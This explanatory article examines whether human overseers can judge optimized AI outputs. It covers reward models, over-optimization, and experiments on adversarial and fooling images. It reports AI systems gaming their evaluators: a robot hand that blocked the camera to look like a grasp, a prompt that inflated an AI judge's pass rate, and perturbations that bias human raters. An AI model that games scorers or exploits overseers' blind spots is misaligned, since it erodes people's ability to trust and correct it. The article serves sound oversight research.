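# Can human overseers tell whether an optimized output reflects real model competence?

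## What is an overseer being asked to judge?

People who train AI systems rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they train the system to raise a score that stands in for it, often one produced by another neural network. A human overseer then judges whether the results are as good as the score indicates. How well people do this is an empirical question that came up early in the history of the technique.

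In 2017 the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an agent (a program that acts in an environment) from human choices instead of a hand-written goal. A person compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A network learned to predict these choices, and the agent was trained to behave in ways the network predicted people would prefer. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand instead blocked the camera's view of the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle and fooled the evaluators. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The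 announcement gives no figures for this episode. The technical paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), covers eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, none of which involves grasping.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe a different kind of failure from the same project. When human feedback stopped early in training, the network overestimated the rewards for some situations nobody had judged, and an agent playing the video game Pong ended up hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win points. Anyone who watches that clip can see that something is wrong. With the robot hand, the evaluators' own choices were mistaken and the network learned the mistake from them, which is why *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists it as a case where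 human feedback was itself a source of error. This is a shared error, meaning one that both the network and the human judge make. More clips from the same camera would not have exposed it, but the white lines did because they changed what the evaluators could see.

Robots still fail in this way. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had a simulated arm try to open a drawer by searching for actions that a network trained on 300 human comparisons would rate highly. When it searched hard, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The arm opened it every time when it only imitated demonstrations. The person who made the comparisons was right on 97.6% of the pairs they decided. Control runs suggested that the failure came from the 55 pairs they could not tell apart.

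### Scores and what they stand for

The network that predicted the evaluators' choices is a learned scorer, meaning a trained network whose output serves as a score. An image classifier can also be a learned scorer. It gives a confidence for each of its labels, and its confidence in "lion" can serve as a score for how lion-like a picture is. The activation of a single unit inside a network, meaning one neuron or channel, can also serve as a score, since researchers can measure it. A feature visualization is an image synthesized to activate a chosen unit strongly, to show what the unit detects.

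An optimized output is an image or text produced by search or training that raises such a score. Competence is the ability the score is meant to measure, and the score can rise without any improvement in competence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a production system where changing a language model's prompt, its standing instructions, raised the pass rate on an AI judge's check of the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

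A program can often check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, so developers do not need a learned scorer for every task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this split in the model Seed1.5-Thinking, whose developers used verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and a learned scorer for open-ended ones. Human judgment therefore matters most for tasks where nobody can specify in advance what counts as a right answer.

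### How a reward model learns from comparisons

For text, the usual learned scorer is a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to predict which output people would prefer. People see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one. The reward model r gives each output a single number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers output a to output b:

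P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores imply a 50% chance that a person prefers either output. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring output to about 73%, and a lead of two to about 88%, much as a gap in chess ratings implies a chance of winning. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only the difference between the two scores enters the training loss. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. For example, people should usually prefer an output that scores 7 to one that scores 5.

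The method is attractive because people have to review very little. In the 2017 project, they reviewed around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, according to Leike and colleagues, and the scorer rated the rest. But people's choices cannot reflect what they cannot see. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty on large torques (turning forces at the robot's joints) from their robotics tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Their instructions to contractors said, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This is a sensible rule for labelling, but it also ties the scorer to how things look from one camera, and the robot hand did well by that standard.

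### Ways to raise a score

Once a scorer exists, there are several procedures for finding outputs that it rates highly, and they differ in how much access they need.

Following the gradient requires access to the network's internals. A program computes the direction in which a small change to each pixel of an image would raise the score, moves every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from the average of a large photograph collection, added a little noise, and repeated these steps until the classifier's confidence in a chosen label reached 99.99%.

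Evolutionary search needs only the classifier's scores. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues ran, a program stores the best image found so far for each of 1,000 labels. It picks one of these images at random, alters it randomly and feeds the result to the classifier. The new image replaces the stored one for any label on which it scores higher. The results depend heavily on how the program represents an image. When each pixel mutates independently, the images look like television static. When the program instead mutates a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, the images tend to be symmetrical, with repeated motifs.

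Best-of-n is simpler still: draw n outputs from a model, score them all and return the top one. Nothing comes out that the model could not have produced anyway, and there is a limit on how far the procedure shifts the model's behaviour. Wahi gives the bound, due to Beirami and colleagues, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

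KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 4.5 for n = 256, so it grows slowly, but the method can still be unsafe. Suppose one output in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets the top score, so the method selects it whenever it is drawn. The chance of drawing such an output is under 2% with 16 draws and about 63% with 1,000.

Reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the outputs. The model generates an answer, the scorer rates it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual objective for language models as

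maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a smaller β permits more drift. The change persists: a habit that raised the score in training carries over into later answers, including ones that no scorer ever rates. Any of these procedures can push a score past the point where real quality stops improving, which researchers call over-optimization.

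### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

A person looking at an optimized output could be doing any of the following:

- Predicting the score. Which label did the classifier give this picture? Which of these two answers did the reward model rate higher? The network's own output settles the matter.
- Noticing the optimization. Is this an ordinary photograph, or did somebody search for it? Here the right answer depends on how the output came about.
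- Judging the quality. Is that a lion? Is the hand holding the object? Is the answer correct? The network's number has no bearing on what counts as right.

Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier result in which a change too small for people to see caused a network to relabel a picture of a lion as a library. Someone who saw the altered picture without knowing its history would correctly say that it shows a lion. If asked what the network called it, they would presumably give the same answer and be wrong. They also couldn't tell that the picture had been altered.

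The robot hand is the opposite case. Its evaluators could probably have predicted the score very well, since the scorer had learned from people's choices, but they were wrong about the grasp. Skill at predicting a scorer is therefore weak evidence of skill at overseeing it, and no evidence where the evaluator and the scorer share an error. Anticipating what a scorer will reward may still help an overseer guess where it will go wrong, and noticing that an output looks like the product of a search is a reason to check it harder. But to decide whether to accept an output, an overseer needs to be able to judge its quality.

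### How researchers measure these abilities

Experiments on images mostly use a forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. For example, Zhou and Firestone (2018) used this design in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* to study images optimized to make a network give a chosen or wrong label. Some were fooling images, meaningless-looking patterns that the network labels confidently. Others were perturbed images, ordinary pictures with slight changes that alter the label. In the basic version, a participant saw one fooling image and two labels, the one the network had given and a foil, which is a wrong answer offered beside the target. Participants were told to "think like a machine" and pick the network's label.

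Random guessing gets 50% of two-option trials right, so that is their chance level. With eight images to choose from, the chance level is 12.5%, and with 48 labels it is about 2%. Readers need to know each design's chance level before comparing percentages across designs. A participant can also beat chance and still make many mistakes, for example by getting 55% of two-option trials right and 45% wrong.

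The choice of foil matters as much as the number of options. One of the images is a round golden blob that the network labelled "bagel". A participant can pick "bagel" over "pinwheel" from colour alone, but has to see something more specific to pick it over "pretzel", the network's second choice for the same image. A forced choice also prevents participants from answering "nothing". In one version, Zhou and Firestone didn't mention machines and just asked "What is this?", but participants still had to choose from the 48 labels.

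Accuracy in these experiments is the share of trials on which a participant's answer agrees with the network's. A participant who picks "bagel" for the blob is marked correct for predicting the network's label, even though the picture doesn't really show a bagel.

When the task is to judge quality, participants usually accept or reject each output, and accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 without reading any of them is 80% accurate. But this judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs accepted as right, is 100%. A more careful judge who accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones is only slightly more accurate, at 85%, but has a false positive rate of 25%. The false positive rate is more informative for oversight because optimization can replace obviously wrong outputs with wrong outputs that look right.

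### Why start with images

Adversarial images are more practical to experiment with than, say, long written answers. The scorer is a particular network that researchers can rerun on any picture to confirm its score, and they know exactly what the search was trying to raise. Participants need no expertise, since nearly everybody knows what a bagel or a robin looks like. This makes it feasible to test 200 people in a single experiment, and it means that participants' mistakes are unlikely to come from a lack of specialist knowledge.

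The comparison with reward models is imperfect, mainly because a reward model learns from human approval. The images that Zhou and Firestone used came from searches that only had to change a classifier's output and took no account of human vision. Training against a reward model pushes outputs towards whatever people tended to approve of, including the things they approved of by mistake, so the errors that survive are more likely to be ones that a human judge also makes.

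## Can people predict how a network labels an image built to fool it?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped their searches would produce images that both people and networks could recognize. Users of PicBreeder, a website where people breed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like, had already made recognizable objects with one of the same techniques. When the team replaced the users' choices with a classifier's score, most of the results looked like nothing in particular. They wrote in their abstract that it is possible to produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that a network labels with near certainty, but they did not test whether people could recognize the images. Zhou and Firestone later did, and their results started a dispute about what it means to recognize such an image.

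### How the fooling images evolved

The main target was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection to assign one of 1,000 labels. Its top label was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test photographs. The second target, LeNet, classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with an error rate below 1%.

The images that look like television static came from what Nguyen and colleagues call the direct encoding, which uses three numbers for the colour of each pixel in a 256 by 256 image. The numbers start out random, and each has a 10% chance of mutating, a rate that halves every 1,000 generations. This worked poorly against AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only about 22%, although the search found images that scored at least 99% for 45 labels.

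The patterned images came from the indirect encoding, which stores a small network that computes the colours, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. In that network, a bell-shaped function of horizontal position makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine function produces repeating bands. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88%, about as high as for real photographs.

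The search only has to find features that distinguish one label from the other 999, and assembling a whole object brings no further benefit. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeat one motif. When the team deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had helped raise it.

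Nguyen and colleagues noticed that these features often help people who already know an image's label see why the network gave it. But they expected that people who didn't know the label would not guess it. They had no data on this, but their expectation anticipated much of what the later experiments found.

### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone recruited participants online and told them about a machine that names what is in pictures, sometimes with surprising results. Every picture they saw had produced a surprising answer, which they had to guess. Each experiment had 200 participants, except the last, which had 400. After the researchers excluded people who quit early or typically answered in under a second, 161 to 195 remained in each experiment, and 368 in the last.

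The first experiment used 48 of the indirectly encoded images. For each image, participants chose between the network's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47. They chose the network's label on 74% of trials. Almost all participants (98%) chose it more than half the time, and agreement with the network was above 50% for 45 of the 48 images.

People can answer many of these trials from colour alone, so the next experiment had participants choose between the network's top two labels for each image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". 91% of participants picked the network's first choice more often than chance, and participants as a group did so for 71% of the images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can pick up on "deeper features" of the images than a shared colour.

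They then showed all 48 labels at once. Agreement with the network was above chance for 88% of participants and 79% of images, and these figures hardly changed when participants were asked what the picture was instead of what the machine had called it. For 63% of the images, the network's label was among the five answers participants gave most often, compared with about 10% expected from random guessing.

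For the static images, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task. Participants saw eight of the images on screen with one label, such as "robin", and five photographs of robins, and had to pick the static image that matched. They matched all eight images at above-chance rates, and 81% of participants performed above chance. Participants also improved from trial to trial, which Zhou and Firestone read as a sign that people can learn to do this. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reworked the public data, gives the simpler explanation that the same eight images stayed on screen across trials, so participants could rule out the ones they had already matched to other labels. The post also notes that these images have a fairly distinct blob in the middle, which makes them less like pure static than the name suggests.

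The remaining experiments used perturbed images. One used 100 handwritten digits that LeNet misclassified after an attack altered up to 14% of the pixels. Participants had to choose the label LeNet had given each image, and the correct digit was not an option. Although 89% of participants did better than chance, "8" dominated their answers whatever the network's label was, according to the blog post. An 8 may just be a natural guess for a digit with extra marks on it.

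Another experiment used 22 photographs, each with a small patch of noise in one corner that covered about 2% of the pixels. One patch made a network label a subway train as a milk can. Participants saw two labels, each with five example photographs, and chose the one they thought the network had given. Of the participants, 87% chose the network's label more often than chance would predict, and all 22 images also scored above chance. The attack's developers had noticed that the patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target object, and in those cases a participant who picks the network's label is naming something visible in the picture.

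The last experiment used computer renderings of 3D objects whose surface texture makes a network mislabel them from several angles, such as an orange labeled as a power drill. Participants saw three views of an object and chose between two labels, and 83% of them picked the network's label more often than expected by chance.

Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuitions predict a network's labels, including its wrong ones, better than researchers had usually assumed. They also thought the results showed some overlap between the features that people and networks use.

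### What "above chance" counts

Apart from the 74% in the first experiment, these figures are counts of people and images that passed a threshold, so they don't show how often participants chose the network's answer. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated each experiment's mean agreement, the average share of trials on which a participant gave the network's answer.

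| Task | Options | Chance level | Mean agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random foil | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice as foil | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
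| Perturbed digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 3D objects | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The gap between the last two columns is widest for the tasks with many options. With 48 labels, nearly 90% of participants counted as above chance, yet the average participant matched the network on fewer than five of the 48 images. None of the 335 people who did the two versions of this task matched it on half or more of the images.

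Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would do on the count. Someone who picks one of 48 labels at random on each of 48 trials will match the network exactly k times with probability

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)^k · (47/48)^(48−k)

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials match. This comes to 36.4% for no matches, 37.2% for exactly one, and 26.4% for two or more. One match in 48 is exactly the chance level, and Zhou and Firestone's method counted half of the people at that level as agreeing with the network. It counted everybody with two or more. The blindfolded group would therefore score

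26.4% + ½ × 37.2% ≈ 45%

So the measure gives 45% when people see nothing at all, and that is the baseline for the 88% and 90%. It also treats a participant with two matches and 46 misses the same as one with 48 matches.

Firestone answered this in his referee report on *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, which the journal eLife published. Suppose somebody says that a diet is totally ineffective. One can test this by asking how much weight the dieters lost on average, or how many of them lost any. If 95% lost some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if most of them lost only a pound. Zhou and Firestone wanted to test whether the images were "totally unrecognizable", so it made sense to count people. Firestone added that a result of 88% is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% readers would have assumed.

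This is right but incomplete. Mean agreement is above chance in every row of the table, so the participants did get some information from the images. Firestone also reported that Nguyen had conceded in a letter that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. But Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2019 paper had made a stronger claim, with phrases like "surprisingly universal agreement", and that Nguyen's team had only said that such images were possible. A count of people above chance can show that an ability exists, but only the mean shows how large it is, which anyone relying on human predictions needs to know.

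The means also say something about what kind of knowledge the participants had. Suppose that for each image a person either knows the network's label or guesses at random. The share of images they know is then

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the same 48 fooling images, this gives 48% with a random foil, 23% with the network's second choice as the foil, and 8% with all the labels on screen. If people had known the label for half of the images, they would also have found it in a longer list, so their knowledge seems to have been looser, enough to reject "pinwheel" for a round golden blob but not enough to arrive at "bagel". Firestone pointed out in the review that participants often answered in a few seconds, too fast to have read all 48 labels, which must explain some of the drop to 8%. It can't explain the drop from 48% to 23%, because both of those tasks showed only two labels.

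The average also hides large differences between images. In the 48-label task, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. For three quarters of the images, the most popular answer was something other than the network's label, which on average came ninth. A few images do look like their labels, such as the "chainlink fence", so people who agree with the network on these are recognizing a sensible label rather than sharing its mistake. Firestone objected that images with above-chance agreement were still a majority, 27 of 48 in this task and 41 of 48 in the two-label task. Those numbers are correct, but they include many images for which participants had only narrowed down the options.

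### Harder foils and other images

If participants were using colour and shape to narrow down the options, they should do much worse when all the options share them. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 fooling images. One shows a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". For each image, 100 participants chose between the network's label and three competing ones, and another 100 chose between the network's label and three random ones. Mean agreement with the network was 49.8% with the random labels and 28.5% with the competing ones, where chance is 25%. The network had picked "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 labels that included all the competing ones.

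Firestone's main objection was that the researchers had picked the foils by eye. They could judge which labels would tempt other people, he argued, so it was no surprise that people chose them. Dujmović and colleagues conceded the danger. They had tried to limit it by leaving out labels close in meaning to the right one, so that "acoustic guitar" never competed with "electric guitar". They also accepted that the result does not show what would happen if people could choose from all 1,000 labels.

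The objection matters less for the present question. How often people can predict this network's labels depends on the alternatives they are offered, so neither 49.8% nor 28.5% is the true rate. Random foils overstate how precisely people can read an image, since most are easy to reject, and foils chosen to be tempting make the task about as hard as it can be. The experiment does show that changing only the foils can lower people's agreement with the network from about twice the chance level to just above it.

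The choice of image matters at least as much. Nguyen's team had evolved five images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the ones that looked most and least like the labelled object. New participants then saw either the best or the worst image for each of ten labels, with random foils. Their agreement with the classifier was far above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the classifier was equally confident about both sets. The team's example in the review was "tile roof", where agreement was 75% with one image and about 17% with another.

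If people and the network recognized tile roofs in the same way, it shouldn't matter much which image people saw. Firestone thought this experiment confirmed the 2019 paper's point that the attack produces some images people can decipher and some they can't. That seems fair. The best and worst of five are extremes by design, so they don't show how common each kind is. Zhou and Firestone had at least used the images from the earlier paper as they found them.

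An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), gives a better idea of how much agreement with the network varies between images, because it did not deliberately select extremes. About 200 people chose from ten labels for each image and said how confident they were in each answer. For the indirectly encoded images, agreement ranged from 5% on one image to 59% on another, where chance was 10%. Participants were far less confident than the network, whose confidence was 99.6%.

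For some kinds of fooling image, people predicted the network's label little better than chance. On the images that Nguyen's team evolved to fool a digit-recognition network, participants agreed with the network 13.5% of the time for the indirect encoding and 10.4% for the direct one, compared with 10% by chance. The small advantage for the indirect encoding came largely from participants' habit of answering "0" or "1".

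Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet, or a later network, ResNet-18, gave a chosen label with over 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images and had to pick the one that matched a label and its example photographs. They were right about a third of the time, as guessing would give, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance for any image. Zhou and Firestone's participants did clearly better than chance on static, but those images came from evolutionary search and had the blobs in the middle. How well people do on "static" depends on the procedure used to make it.

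### When networks agree and people do not

Networks also label fooling images differently from one another, so low agreement between people and a network does not by itself show that people see images in a fundamentally different way. In the original study, Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one copy of AlexNet and showed them to a second copy, which differed only in its random starting values. The two copies gave the same label about 64% of the time. GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label as AlexNet only around 20% of the time. The eLife referees raised this problem, which led to one more experiment.

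Dujmović and colleagues searched 10,000 evolved images for cases where at least nine out of ten different networks gave the same label with high confidence. They kept 20, after removing any that simply looked like the labelled object. If people share whatever the networks have in common, they should agree with the networks on these images. With random foils, people agreed with the networks well above the chance level of 25%. With competitive foils, agreement fell slightly below 25%. People agreed with each other more than with the networks, so they were responding to something in the images rather than guessing, but it usually wasn't what the networks' label described.

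The competitive foils in this experiment came from a better source than the earlier ones. The researchers asked 20 people to write down three labels for each image, then used these to guide their choice of foils from the ImageNet list. This makes low agreement more likely, since the wrong answers were based on ideas people had already had. But it also means that people who name these images themselves tend to give a label other than the networks'.

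### Is it a matter of eyesight?

Zhou and Firestone expected people to fail on some adversarial images because human eyesight is limited. In a well-known example, tiny changes to every pixel of a panda photograph cause a network to label it "gibbon". Such changes can be too small for a monitor to display. People's eyes have limited resolution and sensitivity to contrast, whereas a network gets the exact pixel values. A person who can't see the gibbon pattern may therefore still have much the same concept of a gibbon as the network. Zhou and Firestone concluded that such failures are weak evidence about how people and networks recognize objects.

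They turned this into a prediction, the "knowable noise" conjecture. It is that people will tend to think the images resemble the label if the attack makes visible changes, the images fool other networks too and still work after changes such as rotation, and the network under attack recognizes ordinary pictures about as well as people do. The images that fooled ten networks are a partial test, and the result depends on what "resemble" means. People preferred the networks' label to a random one, which fits the conjecture, but they didn't prefer it to other labels that suit the image. AlexNet's error rate on ordinary photographs also makes it doubtful that the original fooling images met the condition about recognizing ordinary pictures.

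Dujmović and colleagues gave two reasons why the limits of human eyesight can't be the main explanation. First, the same algorithm produced both the tile roof image that people recognized and the one they didn't, and there is no reason to think it used invisible details only in the second. Second, some attacks just change an object's colours or turn it to an unusual angle. People see these changes and ignore them, but the network's label changes. On this view, networks often rely on visible features that people disregard.

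In the review, Firestone accepted this reply for the indirectly encoded images but not for static, and cited experiments in which attacks that took the human retina into account affected people's answers about briefly flashed pictures. That distinction seems reasonable. The bands, blobs and grids of the indirectly encoded images are plainly visible, but in the newly made static, the pattern the network responds to is mixed into random noise. Nobody in this exchange tested whether people could identify that pattern if it were easier to see.

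The argument about eyesight is mainly about whether networks are good models of human vision. Someone predicting what a network will do gets it wrong whether they can't see a feature or see it and think it irrelevant, but the cause affects what might help. A tool that enlarges or amplifies small differences could make up for weak eyesight, but it would not help someone who already sees the feature and dismisses it.

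### Predicting without a list

In all of these experiments, the right answer was on the screen. An overseer predicting how a classifier will label a strange image has to think of the label without a list, and Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could easily do that without some idea of the options. The 48-label task comes closest to this situation, and people were right about 10% of the time, even though its list was about 20 times shorter than the network's. People would probably be right less often if the question were open-ended, except on the few images that do look like their label.

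Participants also knew that every picture had produced a surprising answer. For the perturbed digits, they had to set aside their first impression because the obvious answer wasn't available. An overseer looking through ordinary pictures has no such warning, and so would have no reason to wonder whether a network might label a clearly written 4 as something else.

Sometimes the situation narrows down the possible labels. Zhou and Firestone give the example of odd marks on a speed limit sign, where only a few other numbers are plausible. Results from tasks with few options apply better to such cases, although the perturbed digits are the closest match and agreement there was only 16%. Pooling many people's guesses could also help. When people chose from a list of 48 labels, the network's label was among the group's five most common answers for 63% of the fooling images, so a group with such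 a list could produce a useful shortlist even when most of its members are wrong.

An overseer would at least want to know which images to be unsure about. Zhou and Firestone noted that they couldn't tell in advance which images people would decipher. The classifier's confidence doesn't help, since it was above 99% both for images people found easy and for images on which they did worse than chance.

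## Do such images change what people themselves see?

If the features that raise a network's score also act on human vision, an optimized image could shift an overseer's own judgment and make the overseer a worse check on the network. The guessing tasks with fooling images can't settle this, because a participant who picks "bagel" for a golden blob may only be reasoning about the network, without the blob looking like a bagel to them. Other researchers have therefore asked people for their own judgment of perturbed images, mostly ones where the changes look like faint noise.

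### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Because nobody can follow the gradient of a human brain as an attacker can with a network, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer. A perturbation that fools several networks often fools another network that wasn't used to make it. They optimized each perturbation against ten classifiers at once. They also added a layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does, so that the perturbations would not depend on details people can't see.

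The pictures showed cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, and broccoli or cabbage. Each perturbation made the networks choose the other label in the pair, such as "dog" for a cat. It changed pixels by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see the change but could still recognize the animal or vegetable.

Each of the 38 participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, and then a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed to mask the picture. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

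The exposure had to be brief because people with enough time make hardly any mistakes on such pictures, so a weak influence would not show up in their answers. At 63 milliseconds they make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small change in the error rate can be measured. Elsayed and colleagues also thought that a short exposure would leave little time for feedback between brain areas, which would make human vision more like the networks they used, where signals pass only from input to output.

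Any noise can make a picture harder to recognize, so the team compared each perturbation with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped version has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the labels that two test networks gave to fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%.

People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The standardized effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, which is usually considered medium. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave these figures in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, where they reported the experiment again together with new ones. They also reran the cat and dog task online without a time limit, and the error rate was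 13.5% with the original perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They acknowledged that the perturbations may partly work by covering up details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which would raise errors without making the cat look like a dog.

Another condition in the 2018 experiment avoids this problem. Participants saw a picture of something else, such as an airplane, with a slightly stronger perturbation towards "cat" or "dog", and still had to choose one of those two labels. Noise that merely hid the airplane would not favour either label. Participants chose the targeted label more than half the time in all three groups, most often with spiders and snakes. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

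Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images had fooled people under time pressure but generally did not fool people without a time limit. Their evidence for the second conclusion was thin, consisting mainly of their own inspection of the images and an email survey of 13 participants about a spider that people had often taken for a snake.

### Two versions of the same picture

In their new experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph's main content gave no reason to prefer either version. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in the pair of versions shown.

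| Versions of one photograph | Question | Choices in the networks' direction (95% interval) | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to look more cat-like to networks or less | Which is more cat-like? | 53–55% | One version may just be sharper |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 55–57% | One version may look more distorted |
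| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 55–57% | The question makes little sense |

The results in the last row are the hardest to explain away because participants' choices depended on which question they were asked. Somebody choosing only by which version looked sharper or less distorted would pick the same one whatever the question. For the mirrored perturbations, a control experiment confirmed that the two versions differed in how distorted they looked, but this difference did not explain people's choices.

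The bias increased with the size of the perturbation and was still reliable with a perturbation of 2 levels, where participants in tasks like the cat-or-truck one chose the networks' answer 52% of the time. They were mostly unaware of any influence. Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

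### How small is a bias of 52%?

Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same two-way choice to a network they had not used to make the images. With a perturbation of 2 levels, the network chose the targeted label 85.3% of the time. After the same correction for guessing used for the fooling images, the perturbation guided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

A person is fooled if they give the wrong answer about what a picture shows. People rarely did so when the team showed them single perturbed pictures and asked them to classify what they saw, even at 16 levels. A person who says that one of two omelettes is slightly more cat-like still sees two omelettes. The experiments therefore show that people are sensitive to these perturbations, but not that the perturbations override what people see.

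A bias of this size could still matter when people compare two outputs of about equal quality for a reward model, because a weak, irrelevant cue can then more easily affect their choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52% preference corresponds to a score difference of only ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08. But over 10,000 such comparisons, it would produce about 400 more choices for one side than for the other, and a network might learn that pattern even though no individual noticed it. This is an extrapolation from photographs of everyday objects. Veerabadran and colleagues raise a similar worry about small effects at a very large scale, such as making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they did not test whether perturbations can do this.

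### What people and networks have in common

The shared bias may arise because the networks resemble the brain. The visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which apply small local filters across an image, but not self-attention networks, which divide an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations with each kind, and both biased people in the expected direction. People chose in that direction 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

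When participants compared the two kinds of perturbation directly, they clearly favoured the self-attention versions as more like the target. These perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects in the photograph. Participants were somewhat more likely to choose an image when its perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. The two sets did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast.

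The researchers concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. These are patterns in how groups of many pixels vary together, such as the way edges join into contours, rather than simple properties like average brightness. The results fit this conclusion, but it is partly an inference by elimination, because no experiment varied these statistics while holding everything else constant. The networks were also poor at predicting which images would bias people. Across the three experiments, the correlation between a network's bias on an image and people's bias ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

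If the explanation is right, replacing one kind of network with another would not remove the shared sensitivity, because both kinds learn it from natural images. The sensitivity could then cause shared errors.

### Images without a clear answer

All these experiments started from photographs of recognizable things. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead synthesized images that were ambiguous to neural networks. A classifier's decision boundary is where its highest-scoring label changes, so an image on the boundary between 3 and 7 gets about equal scores for both. The team made handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step they adjusted the picture to move it toward a classifier's boundary between two digits, or to make one classifier confidently label it a 3 and another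 a 7.

They then asked people online which digit they saw, with all ten digits as options and no time limit. Excluding the 154 of 400 participants who failed checks left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

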